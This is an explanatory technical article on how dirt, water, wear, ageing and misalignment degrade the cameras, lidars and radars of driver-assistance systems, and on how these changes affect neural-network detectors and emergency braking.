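# Sensor ageing, contamination and calibration drift in fielded perception systems

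## How a sensor's output changes over years of service

Many cars, lorries and aircraft carry cameras, lidars and radars, and a computer uses their data to warn the driver or pilot, or to brake and steer. A perception system is the whole chain from the sensors to the software's list of objects. In cars, its main use so far is in advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the vehicle when a collision is imminent. Developers train and test these systems mostly on data from sensors that are new, clean and correctly aligned. The vehicle then stays in use for ten or twenty years, during which mud dries on its lenses, grit pits the windscreen, lasers weaken and brackets shift.

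Sensor degradation is the general term for any gradual loss or change in a sensor's output relative to its condition when new. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA and found no robust body of research on the subject.

### From a scene to a list of objects

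A camera is a passive sensor, which means it emits nothing and only collects light that the sun, street lamps or headlights cast on the scene. A lens focuses this light on a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels, and each pixel converts the light it receives during a fraction of a second into a number. One frame is a grid of these numbers. Each pixel's position in the grid corresponds to a direction in space, and the software needs the camera's focal length and a few similar parameters, called the intrinsic calibration, to convert between the two. It also needs the camera's position and orientation relative to the vehicle, called the extrinsic calibration. A single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it, for instance from the point where an object touches the road or from the difference between the images from two cameras side by side.

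Lidar emits laser light and times the echo. The distance to the object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between emission and return, so an echo from a car 100 metres away arrives after about 0.67 microseconds. Repeating this measurement in many directions produces a point cloud, which is a set of positions in space, each recorded with the strength of its echo.

Radar does the same with radio waves, usually at about 24 or 77 gigahertz in cars, and also measures an object's speed from the change in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo (the Doppler effect). Its output is much sparser than a point cloud, often just a short list of reflections with distance, direction, speed and strength. Stowe and colleagues point out that radio waves at these frequencies pass easily through a plastic cover that blocks all visible light. A radar can therefore work behind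 a bumper, where a camera cannot, and the same layer of dirt can block one sensor but barely affect another.

The data then go to a trained model, in most current systems a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For training, people draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in recorded frames, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network's boxes lie close to the hand-drawn ones. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. For each new frame, the network outputs candidate boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1. Further software drops the boxes with low scores, tracks the rest from frame to frame, often merges them with detections from another sensor, and passes the result to a function such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). The weights summarise features of the training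 frames, such as how sharp the edge of a leg usually is or how bright a wet road is. If none of those frames was recorded through a pitted windscreen, the developer has no particular reason to expect the weights to suit frames recorded through one.

### Five kinds of degradation

Contamination, or soiling, is removable matter on a lens, window or cover, such as dried mud on a reversing camera. Wear is permanent surface damage, such as the small pits that flying grit leaves in the windscreen in front of a forward-facing camera.

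Component ageing inside a lidar may cause its laser to emit less light after thousands of hours of use, making echoes from distant, dark objects too weak to detect. Thermal drift is a change in focus, geometry or noise caused by temperature. For example, when a camera behind the glass of a parked car heats up in the sun, its parts expand and the sharpest image no longer falls exactly on the chip. Most of this change reverses as the camera cools, but repeated heating and cooling can leave a lasting change.

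Misalignment is a difference between the sensor's actual orientation or position and the one the software assumes. If a knock turns a camera by one degree and nobody corrects the stored value, the software places a car 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to the side of where it is. Engineers use the term calibration drift when the gap between true and stored calibration parameters grows over time.

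Three questions separate these kinds in practice.

| Kind | Can it be reversed? | Can the driver see it? | One vehicle or the whole fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Usually, by cleaning; tree sap and tar resist | Often, if the driver looks at the lens; not behind a bumper | One vehicle, though winter salt reaches a whole region |
| Wear | Only with a new part (or coating) | Partly; pits show up against a low sun | One vehicle, depending on mileage and roads |
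| Component ageing | Only with a new part | Rarely; yellowed plastic is an exception | Tends towards every vehicle with that part |
| Thermal drift | Mostly, by cooling; some change may remain | No | Every vehicle of the design in a similar climate |
| Misalignment | Yes, by realignment or recalibration | Rarely | Usually one vehicle; a weak bracket design affects all |

The driver can therefore do little more than clean a dirty lens, and only if it is within reach. The last column matters more to those who approve or monitor a fleet. Mud and stone chips differ from car to car, so inspecting one used car tells an engineer little about the next. Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, warn that behaviour in the field becomes unpredictable mainly because of this individual exposure. By contrast, a laser that weakens faster than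 its maker expected would remove the safety margin from all cars of a model at roughly the same age.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a position paper without measurements, uses a different scheme, adopted from earlier work, with five groups of "noise factors" for cameras: variation between new units, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems in the vehicle. It then classifies each factor by whether it alters the brightness of pixels, their position, or both. This distinction is useful for a perception model because a film of dust mainly changes brightness, while a shifted bracket moves the whole picture without changing its brightness. The first group covers differences present from the start, since the lens and chip may be slightly misaligned when the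 camera leaves the factory.

### Failures, weather and a wet lens

A sensor with a broken cable delivers no data, which software can detect at once. Stowe and colleagues excluded complete malfunctions from their study because the industry already handles faults that are easy to self-diagnose. A degraded sensor keeps delivering frames or points in the right format and at the right rate, and most of them look plausible. This continued output distinguishes degradation from malfunction more reliably than the speed of onset does. A bump in a car park can misalign a radar in a tenth of a second, and Stowe and colleagues list such cases as sudden degradation. The radar then keeps working for years with the wrong orientation, so the fault belongs with other misalignments rather than with complete malfunctions.

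Rain and fog also weaken signals, but they are in the air between the sensor and the object. Stowe and colleagues distinguish these cases by numbering the media that a signal passes through. Medium 0 includes the scratches, ageing and alignment of the sensor and its cover. Medium 1 is a film on the sensor and medium 2 is the weather beyond it, with water listed under both.

A lens that is still wet ten minutes after the rain has stopped is hard to classify, because weather caused the film and it will probably dry on its own. One test is to place a second car with a clean, dry lens in the same spot. If its camera delivers the same poor image, the cause is the scene; otherwise, it is the first sensor's condition. By this test the film is contamination, even if it lasts only briefly.

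Frames that developers record in the rain typically combine falling rain, a dark sky, a shiny road and a wet lens. A dataset with thousands of frames labelled "rain" may therefore contain few examples of a wet lens under a clear sky with a low sun. A rule that restricts a driving function during rain would not apply in those conditions either, because it is not raining.

### The sensor's condition as a variable

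All of this fits in one line:

x = g(scene, θ)

Here x is the sensor's output, a frame or a point cloud. The scene includes the road, the objects on it, the light and the weather. θ (theta) lists quantities that describe the sensor's condition, such as the transmittance of the cover (the share of light or radio power that passes through it), the sharpness of the lens, the power of the laser and the true orientation of the housing. The function g represents the physics and electronics that produce x from the scene and θ.

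Suppose a car drives the same commute for twelve years, and traffic, road and weather stay statistically the same, so the distribution of scenes is constant. The distribution of x still changes, because θ moves from its value θ₀ when the sensor was new to a later value θ₁, and g then maps the same scenes to different outputs. The result is an input shift, meaning that sensor data in service are distributed differently from the data used for training and testing. Each vehicle in a fleet has its own θ, and these values probably spread out as the vehicles age.

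A simplified calculation shows how a dirty sensor cover can change a detector's test results. Suppose the cover passes 80% of the light and scatters some stray light evenly over the image, so that a brightness s becomes 0.8s + 20. A pedestrian of brightness 40 stands against a background of 60. Through a clean cover, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 20/100 = 0.20. Through the dirty cover, the brightnesses become 52 and 68, and the contrast falls to 16/120, or about 0.13. Suppose also that detector A finds a pedestrian whenever the contrast is above 0.15, and detector B whenever it is above 0.10. Both find all of a thousand such pedestrians recorded with clean sensors, but with the dirty cover A finds none, while B still finds them all.

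No amount of clean-sensor data could have shown how the two detectors differ on these pedestrians. Suppose A(θ) is the share of scenes in which the model gives the right answer when the sensor is in condition θ. A test on data from new sensors, in condition θ₀, estimates A(θ₀). More test frames make that estimate more precise but provide no information about A(θ₁), where θ₁ is the condition of an aged sensor. Estimating A(θ₁) requires either data from sensors in that condition or solid knowledge of how the sensor's output x changes with θ and how strongly those changes affect the model.

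Accuracy does not necessarily fall as a sensor ages. Training data may include frames that are dim or blurred for other reasons, and developers often add artificial blur and noise. In the Virginia Tech experiments by Stowe and colleagues, some treatments reduced the scatter in a sensor's readings. The accuracy figure for a new sensor therefore does not show whether accuracy will fall with age.

When misalignment turns a camera by one degree, its frames still look ordinary, and the network may draw its boxes as well as before. The error enters when the software converts pixels to directions using the stored orientation, which is a copy of part of θ₀. The same pixels now correspond to different directions, but the software still computes the old ones. A test that scores only the boxes in the image would miss this error.

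Testing at many values of θ is one response, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 camera noise factors and give each only two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for scratches. After they remove contradictory combinations, the "usage" group alone has 108, and the other four groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24. Together these make about 81 million combinations, although further dependencies between the groups would rule some out. They propose including the sensor's condition in the requirement itself. For example, the model shall find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead under a stated set of conditions, of which "no degradation" is just one. This makes clear what a test result covers, but not which of the millions of cases to test, and they say that they still have to work out how to prioritise. They also define scratches as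 "low" if the perception model can tolerate them and "high" if they impair detection, so the boundary cannot be determined from the glass alone and would have to be found again for each model.

In 2021, Fleck and colleagues called the combination of sensor degradation and its effect on AI processing a validation gap. Component durability tests do not close this gap, because they only establish whether a sensor survives heat, vibration and water. Four years later, Stowe and colleagues still reported that sensors may degrade in ways that current development and test methods do not anticipate.

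### How long vehicles last and how long sensors should

The average light vehicle in the United States (cars, SUVs and pickups) was 12.1 years old in 2021, according to an industry figure quoted by Stowe and colleagues. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put the average at 12.8 years, with 289 million vehicles in operation. For 2026, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026) gives 13 years, citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, while Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* gives 12.9 years, citing a trade association.

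However, Stowe and colleagues also cite a 2018 specification sheet from Continental, a large German supplier, that lists an expected lifetime of 10,000 hours or 10 years for some long-range passenger-car radars.

Average age understates how long vehicles last, because the vehicles it counts are still on the road. S&P Global Mobility puts the share of vehicles scrapped each year at 4.5%, which would mean an average life of about 22 years if it held steady. But the oldest vehicles in the average mostly have no such sensors. Stowe and colleagues quote a figure of nearly 93% of new US models with at least one ADAS feature in 2019, and cars from that year do not turn ten until 2029, so the mismatch is still growing.

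Most private cars reach the ten-year limit before the 10,000-hour limit, because they drive less than the roughly two and three-quarter hours a day it would take to reach both at once. A taxi on the road for twelve hours a day reaches 10,000 hours in less than two and a half years.

A sensor's design life is the period for which the supplier has designed it to work, and a radar may work well long after that period ends. Stowe and colleagues looked for published requirements for the in-service reliability of ADAS sensors, and for measurements of it, and found no robust research on either.

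## Dirt and water in front of cameras

When a camera is focused on the road, anything on its own lens is far out of focus. A speck of dust appears as a wide, faint smudge, and a coat of fine dust may only make the whole picture duller. How much contamination harms a detector depends on how much light it blocks, how much stray light it adds, where it appears in the picture and, for water, how it bends light.

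### Why a speck becomes a smudge

Each pixel collects light through the whole opening of the lens. The entrance pupil is this opening as it appears from the front, and in a small camera it may be 2 mm wide. Light from a distant point on the road then enters as a beam 2 mm wide, which the lens focuses onto one pixel. A small speck in the beam blocks only some of this light.

In NASA's *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008), meant for testing machine-vision software, the share of light a pixel loses to an opaque particle equals the share of its beam's cross-section that the particle covers. An opaque speck 1 mm wide directly in front of a 2 mm pupil covers (1/2)² = 1/4 of the area, so it blocks a quarter of the light. A translucent speck of the same size blocks less. The losses from separate specks add up, so a hundred opaque specks 0.1 mm wide, scattered over the same pupil,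 also block a quarter.

Dirt darkens more pixels the closer it is to the lens pupil. A 1 mm speck right at a 2 mm pupil darkens the whole picture by a quarter. Further forward, the beams from different directions are separated, so the speck dims only part of the picture. On a cover 10 mm ahead of the pupil, it dims a circle about 17 degrees wide, of which only the middle 6 degrees lose the full quarter. On a windscreen 50 mm ahead, the dimmed circle is 3.4 degrees wide, which is still larger than the angular height of a pedestrian 50 metres away (about 2 degrees). A patch of mud 5 mm wide on that windscreen completely blocks some beams and blacks out a circle that is also 3.4 degrees wide, with a blurred rim.

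A narrower aperture makes dust spots smaller and darker, because the same speck fills more of a narrower beam. NASA compared spots computed by a model with photographs taken through a dusty lens at three apertures, and the two looked alike. For simplicity, the model includes only the light that dust removes.

### Light that the dirt adds

Dirt also sends light of its own into the camera, by scattering or reflecting whatever falls on it. A simple formula combines both effects for each pixel:

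image = (1 − α) × scene + α × dirt

Here α is the share of the pixel's beam that the dirt blocks, from 0 for clean glass to 1 when the beam is fully blocked. "Scene" is the brightness the pixel would record without dirt, and "dirt" is the brightness of the dirt itself. Because α is an average over the width of the aperture, it changes gradually from pixel to pixel even where the mud has a sharp edge. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) derives a more general version, in which the added light need not be proportional to the blocked share.

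Wherever α is below 1, the fine detail of the scene survives at reduced strength. Multiplying the scene by a slowly changing factor makes the edge of a kerb fainter but does not blur it.

Gu and colleagues separately measured the light that dirt adds to an image by projecting a checkerboard onto a scene, shifting it in small steps and photographing each step through a dirty lens. A point inside a black square gives off no light, so any brightness recorded there had to come from the dirt. This brightness depended on the total light falling on the lens, not on the part of the scene behind the dirt. A fully lit picture calculated from these measurements differed from a real one by 0.6% on average.

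*Scattering from Particulate Contaminants*, a book chapter on stray light, describes how particles on a camera's optics scatter sunlight into the image even when the sun is out of view. Gu and colleagues caution that their simplified formula fails when much more light comes from some directions than from others, as is probably the case with a low sun or oncoming headlights at night.

The dirty cover in the earlier calculation, which turned a brightness s into 0.8s + 20, fits the formula with α = 0.2 and a dirt brightness of 100. It lowered the pedestrian's contrast from 0.20 to 0.13. With the same dirt on the glass, the contrast recovers to 0.19 if a cloud hides the sun and the dirt's brightness falls to 10. If a low sun raises the dirt's brightness to 250, the contrast drops to 0.09, and even detector B, which needed 0.10, misses the pedestrian. Dimming alone would have left the contrast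 at 0.20, because it scales the pedestrian and the background by the same factor.

### Mud, films and drops

Thick mud and squashed insects are opaque. Where such a patch is wider than the beam, α reaches 1 and the picture shows none of the scene. Dust, dried salt and thin smears are semi-transparent, with α between 0 and 1, and mainly lower the contrast. According to *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025), thin layers add light to the picture mostly by scattering ambient light, and thick ones by reflecting it from their surface.

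Clean water blocks little light, but a drop acts as a small, badly shaped lens. The pixels behind it receive a mixture of light from parts of the scene they would not normally image. The formula does not describe this because it only accounts for brightness added to or removed from a pixel.

Mud also stays in place longer than water, covering the same pixels for hours while the scene moves past. A parked car hidden behind a patch of mud in one frame may therefore be visible next to it a moment later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this in *Let's See Clearly* to restore video from a moving camera, filling in the affected regions from several frames. The method is less reliable for obstacles in the car's path, which stay in nearly the same direction as the car approaches and can remain hidden behind the same patch until they appear large enough to show around its edges.

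Water drops run, merge, dry and get wiped away, so a detector may miss a car in one frame and find it in the next. Software that tracks objects over time can bridge these gaps when they are short.

### How much mud, and where

The obvious measure of contamination is the percentage of the picture it covers. Csikor and Hollósi (2026), in *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, tested how well this percentage predicts the drop in a detector's performance. They used aiSim, a commercial driving simulator, to render six scenes: a car park, a roundabout, a city-centre street, a main road in heavy snow, and a residential street once in dry weather and once in rain. The clean set had 7,288 images, and they added ten versions of each scene with increasing amounts of mud, which made about 72,880 dirty images.

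Six families of detectors, each in several sizes, were then used to find pedestrians and vehicles in these images: YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLOv11, YOLOv12 and RT-DETR. All had been trained only on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The scores included recall, the share of actual objects that the model finds, and mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Csikor and Hollósi combined the relative losses on four such scores into a robustness index. An index of 1 means the mud changed nothing, and 0.8 means an average loss of 20%.

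Mud lowered the scores of every model family. The smallest models lost the most, although they had scored competitively on clean images. Medium-sized models were nearly as robust as the largest ones, and the YOLOv11 family had the highest index at almost every level of mud. A developer who chooses a small model based on its clean-image scores, perhaps to save computing power in the car, may therefore be choosing the one that dirt affects most.

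The index fell unevenly as coverage rose, with a marked dip at about 12% coverage for several families. To explain the dip, Csikor and Hollósi calculated a second measure that gives more weight to dirty pixels near the centre of the picture, and it peaked at the same level. They conclude that mud near the centre does more harm than the same amount near the edge. That is plausible for a forward-facing camera, because distant road users, which look small, appear mostly near the centre. The evidence is thin, though, because the simulator placed the mud at random and the argument relies on the dip and the peak coinciding at one level of coverage. A better test would keep the amount of mud constant and move it around the picture.

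Their definition of coverage counts a pixel as dirty if its brightness differs from the clean image by more than a set threshold. A thin film just above the threshold therefore counts as much as solid mud, and mud that matches the brightness of the road behind it does not count at all. A soiling-detection network that reports only a percentage would likewise give the braking software no information about such differences.

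Coverage still matters a great deal. In virtual tests cited by Csikor and Hollósi, Son and colleagues (2023) varied both the extent and the colour of the blockage and found that extent was the decisive factor. Both studies used simulators, and Csikor and Hollósi did not know how aiSim generates its mud, so it is uncertain whether its patches blur as they would in real optics.

### Drops on coated and bare glass

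In *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real water and put a flat cover glass 0.7 mm thick in front of a camera, either bare or with a water-repellent coating. The contact angle, which is the angle between the glass and the side of a drop, measured through the water, was 66 degrees on the bare glass and 112.5 degrees on the coated glass, so water spreads out on the bare glass and forms beads on the coating.

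This changes how much of the camera's beam a drop covers. If a drop is shaped like a slice cut from a sphere, 3 microlitres of water at these two angles spread about 2.7 mm wide on bare glass and just under 2 mm wide on coated glass. In front of a 2 mm pupil, the drop on bare glass can fill the entire beam, while the drop on coated glass leaves a narrow gap.

To measure sharpness, the researchers photographed a slanted black-and-white edge one metre away and calculated MTF50, the fineness of detail at which contrast falls to half. Single drops of 1 to 10 microlitres in the centre of the glass reduced MTF50 by up to 20% on the coated cover and by more than 60% on average on the bare one. They then sprayed the covers with up to 1 millilitre of water. At 1 millilitre, drops covered 44% of the coated glass and 55% of the bare glass. MTF50 on the bare glass was almost zero at both 0.5 and 1 millilitre.

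For the detection tests, the camera filmed a large monitor between two halogen lamps, which imitated headlights and street lamps. In one test, the monitor showed five people at distances from 5 to 50 metres. With a clean cover, the YOLOv8 detector reached an mAP of 0.989 for the largest figures and 0.74 for the smallest. Single drops reduced the mAP most for the small figures, which represent people far enough away for a car to brake in time. On bare glass, drops larger than 3 microlitres reduced the mAP to zero.

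Kim and colleagues also used 600 images from road traffic and surveillance cameras, with seven kinds of object and four detectors of different design. All four lost accuracy behind sprayed glass. Across all detection tests, losses reached 90% on bare glass and stayed below 60% on coated glass. The two surfaces differed much less in covered area than in accuracy loss, which suggests that the shape of the drops matters as well as the area they cover.

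These figures come from a severe and artificial set-up. The single drops sat in the middle of the glass, the scene was a flat picture on a screen, and neither wind nor wipers moved the water. Two of the researchers, including one of the two corresponding authors, worked for a company called Microsystems, and the article argues that cleaning technology is important.

### Wet and dirty windscreens on the test track

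A detector's drop in performance on single images does not show whether a car would still brake in time. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four fairly new crossovers, all from model year 2020 with 500 to 15,000 miles on them, on a closed road in California.

AAA simulated rain by spraying one litre of water per minute over the windscreen from a nozzle while the wipers ran at a medium setting. The road was dry, the air ahead was clear, and no water reached the radar, so the test isolated the wet windscreen from the other effects of rain. To simulate a dirty windscreen, AAA dipped a stamp about 15 cm square, with a random pattern of spots, in a concentrated mixture of dirt and insect particles and pressed it on the glass in front of the camera.

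In the braking tests, each car approached a stationary soft dummy car at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h), and the driver did not intervene. AAA left out the Volkswagen Tiguan's results after learning that its emergency braking uses only radar. The table shows collisions per run for the other three cars.

| Car and speed | Clean and dry | Wet | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
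| Buick Enclave, 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AAA reports collisions in 17% of wet-windscreen runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The 17% is two collisions in twelve planned runs, but only ten took place because AAA stopped testing the RAV4 at that speed after two impacts. The RAV4 alone accounts for the whole increase over the dry-windscreen runs, so the percentages are weak evidence about cars in general.

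In its worst run, the RAV4 warned of the dummy at 40 metres and began to brake at 23 metres, almost the same distances as with a dry windscreen, but still hit it at 22 mph (36 km/h). The braking must have been weaker on average, which would fit a system that stopped detecting the dummy after it had started to brake. This run would have looked normal in a test that recorded only first detection.

The wet windscreen affected lane keeping more widely. All four cars drove the test lane four times at 45 mph (72 km/h), and they crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 runs. The Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs. AAA found no clear effect from the dirty windscreen, with cars leaving the lane in two runs, compared with one when the glass was clean.

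The good results with dirt call for some caution, because zero collisions in 24 braking runs would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12%, even if all the runs were independent. AAA did not test denser dirt. It also avoided testing when the sun was low, which is when a film on the glass adds the most light to the picture, according to the mixing formula.

### Coatings, weathering and cleaning

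A water-repellent coating gathers water into beads that cover less of the glass and slide off sooner. On the upright covers that Kim and colleagues used, drops slid off the coated glass once they exceeded 5 microlitres, but stayed on bare glass up to 10. The remaining beads still scattered light and changed the colours in the picture. Csikor and Hollósi report that water-repellent lenses also did better in wind-tunnel experiments by Pao and colleagues (2024), though Kim and colleagues object that those tests used only a stop sign.

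Transparent coatings on camera covers are thin, and sunlight, grit and repeated wiping gradually break them down. In *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues (2022) built a test stand to study how this wear affects cleaning. The stand soiled and cleaned camera covers in repeatable cycles, and image analysis measured the loss of picture quality in each cycle. They tested three coatings that contained fluorine and aged them by accelerated weathering. They assessed the degradation by measuring each coating's contact angle with water and its surface chemistry, using X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy to identify the elements in the outermost few nanometres. The method could detect differences in how well the coatings performed.

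Judging by the droplet measurements, a worn coating may leave a car's camera lens wetter than an intact one would after the same shower. If wear lowers the contact angle from 112.5 to 66 degrees, a 3-microlitre drop covers about twice the area, and drops up to twice as large stay on the glass. The owner can wipe off the water but can't restore the coating, and wiping a gritty lens may add scratches.

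Cleaning removes the contamination but does not return the sensor to its original condition θ₀. A wet-lens test on a new cover measures the coating at its best, so the result may be too favourable for the same car five years later. To check this, a tester would have to weather the cover before wetting or soiling it.

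## Scratched, pitted and replaced windscreens

Most forward-facing car cameras sit behind the windscreen, close to the rear-view mirror, and the glass alters their images in two ways. Pits and scratches, which accumulate with every year on the road, scatter some of the light that hits them. The glass also bends light smoothly, like a very weak and slightly irregular lens, an effect called optical aberration. Even a new windscreen has some aberration, so replacing worn glass removes the scatter but changes the aberration.

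### Wear and mileage

Sand and small stones strike the windscreen at roughly the speed of the car and chip out pits, mostly less than a millimetre wide. Wipers drag grit across the glass and leave fine scratches along their arcs. Ice scrapers add scratches in varying directions.

Allen (1970), in *Automobile Windshields, Surface Deterioration*, examined thirteen used windscreens from General Motors cars by photographing headlights through them. Wiper damage seemed to increase with mileage, while damage from ice scraping and hand cleaning had no relation to mileage or age. Allen rated eight of the thirteen as noticeably increasing headlight glare, and four as unsafe for night driving.

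In the 1980s, researchers built a device that measured the light scattered by windscreens on complete cars in full daylight, and *An Instrument to Measure Scattered Light Due to Windshield Wear* gives results for 300 vehicles. Timmermann and Gehring (1986), in *Field Measurement of Windshield Surface Wear*, report on 700. Damage from small stones rose in proportion to mileage, and wiper damage rose faster than that. Cars with the same mileage could have very different scattered-light values, depending on how their owners used them.

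Cook, Quigley and Tait (2002), in *Quality and field of vision*, a study for the UK transport department, measured 24 original windscreens that had covered between 10 and just over 100,000 miles. They shone a lamp through each windscreen towards a calibrated camera and put a disc on the glass to hide the lamp itself, so any brightness around the disc came from scattered light. This brightness rose by about 0.2 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) for every 10,000 miles. From tests with people, they had estimated that scattered light of 3.33 cd/m² hides objects on an unlit road from a driver behind a typical installed windscreen. Their fitted line reaches this value at 110,000 miles, and they recommended checking at that mileage whether the glass needs replacing.

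That line leaves out four windscreens, driven between 50,000 and 90,000 miles, that scattered far more light than the others. Including them makes the line steeper, and the same calculation then gives only about 70,000 miles. Cook and colleagues suggest that these cars may have been parked outdoors, or driven mostly on fast roads or near building sites. Many cars are used in these ways, so there is little reason to exclude them when setting a safety limit. A straight line may also be the wrong shape if wiper damage accelerates, as Timmermann and Gehring found.

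Cook and colleagues also measured the greasy film that builds up on the inside of the glass from polluted air, smoke and vapours from plastic trim. In four cars, this film added an average of 3.9 cd/m² per 1,000 miles, nearly 200 times the rate from abrasion. It wipes off, so it counts as contamination, and they advised cleaning the inside every 859 miles or 19 days. However, a camera's housing often covers the glass in front of the lens, so the driver cannot reach it. The film may build up more slowly there, but the researchers measured only open glass.

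None of these surveys measured the small area of windscreen in front of a camera, since few cars had cameras at the time. Wipers and glass have also changed since the 1980s, so the reported rates may no longer hold, even if the mechanism is the same.

### How scattered light hides a pedestrian

A pit 0.2 mm wide in front of a camera with a 2 mm pupil covers only 1% of a pixel's beam, so it blocks too little light to matter. It harms the image by adding stray light. The pit's walls slope at many angles and refract light in many directions, so some sunlight that would otherwise have missed the pixel reaches it. A scratch scatters light mainly at right angles to its length, which produces streaks around a bright lamp. Because the glass is far out of focus, the stray light spreads across a wide part of the picture as a veil.

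An even veil of brightness V adds the same amount to a pedestrian and to the background. For the pedestrian of brightness 40 against a background of 60, the contrast becomes

20 / (100 + 2V)

Without a veil of scattered light, the contrast between the pedestrian and the background is 0.20. Detector A needs a contrast above 0.15, so it misses the pedestrian once the veil's brightness, V, exceeds about 17. Detector B needs 0.10 and fails when V reaches 50. If the scene is ten times darker, with brightnesses of 4 and 6, a V of 5 is enough to make both detectors fail. This is why oncoming headlights can impair detection as much at night as a low sun does by day.

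Software can subtract a uniform veil of scattered light, and a network trained on images with varied contrast may tolerate one. But subtraction does not remove the random noise that the extra light adds, and it cannot recover pixels that the sun has saturated.

The brightness of the veil depends on both the glass and the light source. The stray-light coefficient isolates the effect of the glass by dividing the brightness of the veil in cd/m² by the light falling on the glass in lux. A windscreen with twice the coefficient produces a veil twice as bright under the same sun. The coefficient changes with the angle between the light source and the viewing direction, so one value cannot describe a whole evening's drive. An average over a large area also hides a single deep pit, so some instruments also record a peak value. *Vision Impairment by Worn Windshields During Night-Time Driving* describes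 such a stray-light analyser and field tests in which badly worn glass shortened the distance at which drivers could see objects.

Haze is a simpler measure. In the usual test for transparent plastics, it is the percentage of transmitted light that strays more than 2.5 degrees from its original direction. That angle is slightly larger than the angular height of a pedestrian 50 metres away, so light that strays by one degree can badly blur the pedestrian's image without adding to the measured haze. Two panes with the same haze may also scatter light in different directions and so produce different veiling glare under the same sun.

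### Worn glass in front of people and cameras

Even small percentages of haze affect drivers. *The Influence of Windshields with Lower Light Transmission in Driver's Vision* (1987) reports simulator tests in which the risk of accidents at night grew rapidly with only 1.2% haze when objects had very low contrast. Cook and colleagues cite another experiment in which people viewing the faintest objects answered correctly 75% of the time through clear glass and 55% of the time with 1.5% scatter.

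In *Worn windscreens* (Bolling and Sörensen, 2009), 24 people drove a simulator behind three real windscreens, one unused, one from a vehicle that had covered 150,000 km and one from a vehicle that had covered 350,000 km. A lamp in front of the glass imitated a setting sun. Drivers saw a cone on the road about 131 metres later through the most worn windscreen than through the unused one, a loss of roughly 65% of the sight distance. They drove about 15 km/h slower on average behind worn glass, but still braked and swerved harder around obstacles. No one hit an obstacle behind the unused windscreen, while 4% of passes ended in a collision behind the 150,000 km glass and 8% behind the most worn. With two obstacles per drive, that is only about two and four collisions out of 48 passes each, too few for a statistical test, so the loss of sight distance is much stronger evidence.

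These results do not translate directly into camera errors. A camera cannot avoid glare as a driver does, by lowering the sun visor or moving their head. Single pits also affect a camera more because its pupil is smaller. The 0.2 mm pit covers 1% of a 2 mm camera pupil but only about 0.1% of a 6 mm human pupil, so the veil in a camera picture is probably less even.

No published study appears to link naturally worn windscreens to the errors of a current perception model. Such a study would need to record the same scenes through new windscreens and worn ones of known mileage, including some scenes with a low sun or headlights.

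Researchers have used artificial scratches instead. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of altered driving scenes, blends scratch textures from public sources into the images. It uses the same mixing formula as for dirt, but takes the brightness of the scratch from the texture rather than from the light in the scene, so a scratch looks the same at sunset as under cloud. The thin, sharp lines also look more like scratches on a photograph than on an out-of-focus pane. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) used real engraved covers, but optimised the scratch patterns to mislead models that estimate distance. Stowe and colleagues used sandblasted plates as a substitute for wear.

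### Bending by the shape of the glass

A windscreen is two curved sheets of glass with a plastic layer between them. Small irregularities in the raw glass, and others from bending and laminating it, slightly deflect light passing through it. Heat can also deform the glass in service. *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* (2026) simulates how heat from a defroster affects the camera's image.

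Light from a distant point can be pictured as a series of flat sheets, or wavefronts, travelling towards the camera. Where the glass is slightly thicker, it delays the wavefront. The wavefront error W(x, y) is the resulting difference in optical path, in metres, at each point across the beam. The lens forms the sharpest point it can when the wavefront is perfectly flat, and curvature or twisting blurs that point.

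Engineers usually write W as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials, each multiplied by a coefficient:

W(x, y) = c₀Z₀ + c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂ + …

The tilt terms, Z₁ and Z₂, shift the picture without blurring it. The defocus term is bowl-shaped and blurs the picture equally in all directions. The astigmatism term is saddle-shaped, so lines in one direction come into focus at a different distance from lines at right angles to them. The shapes are mathematically independent, so measuring one coefficient gives no information about another.

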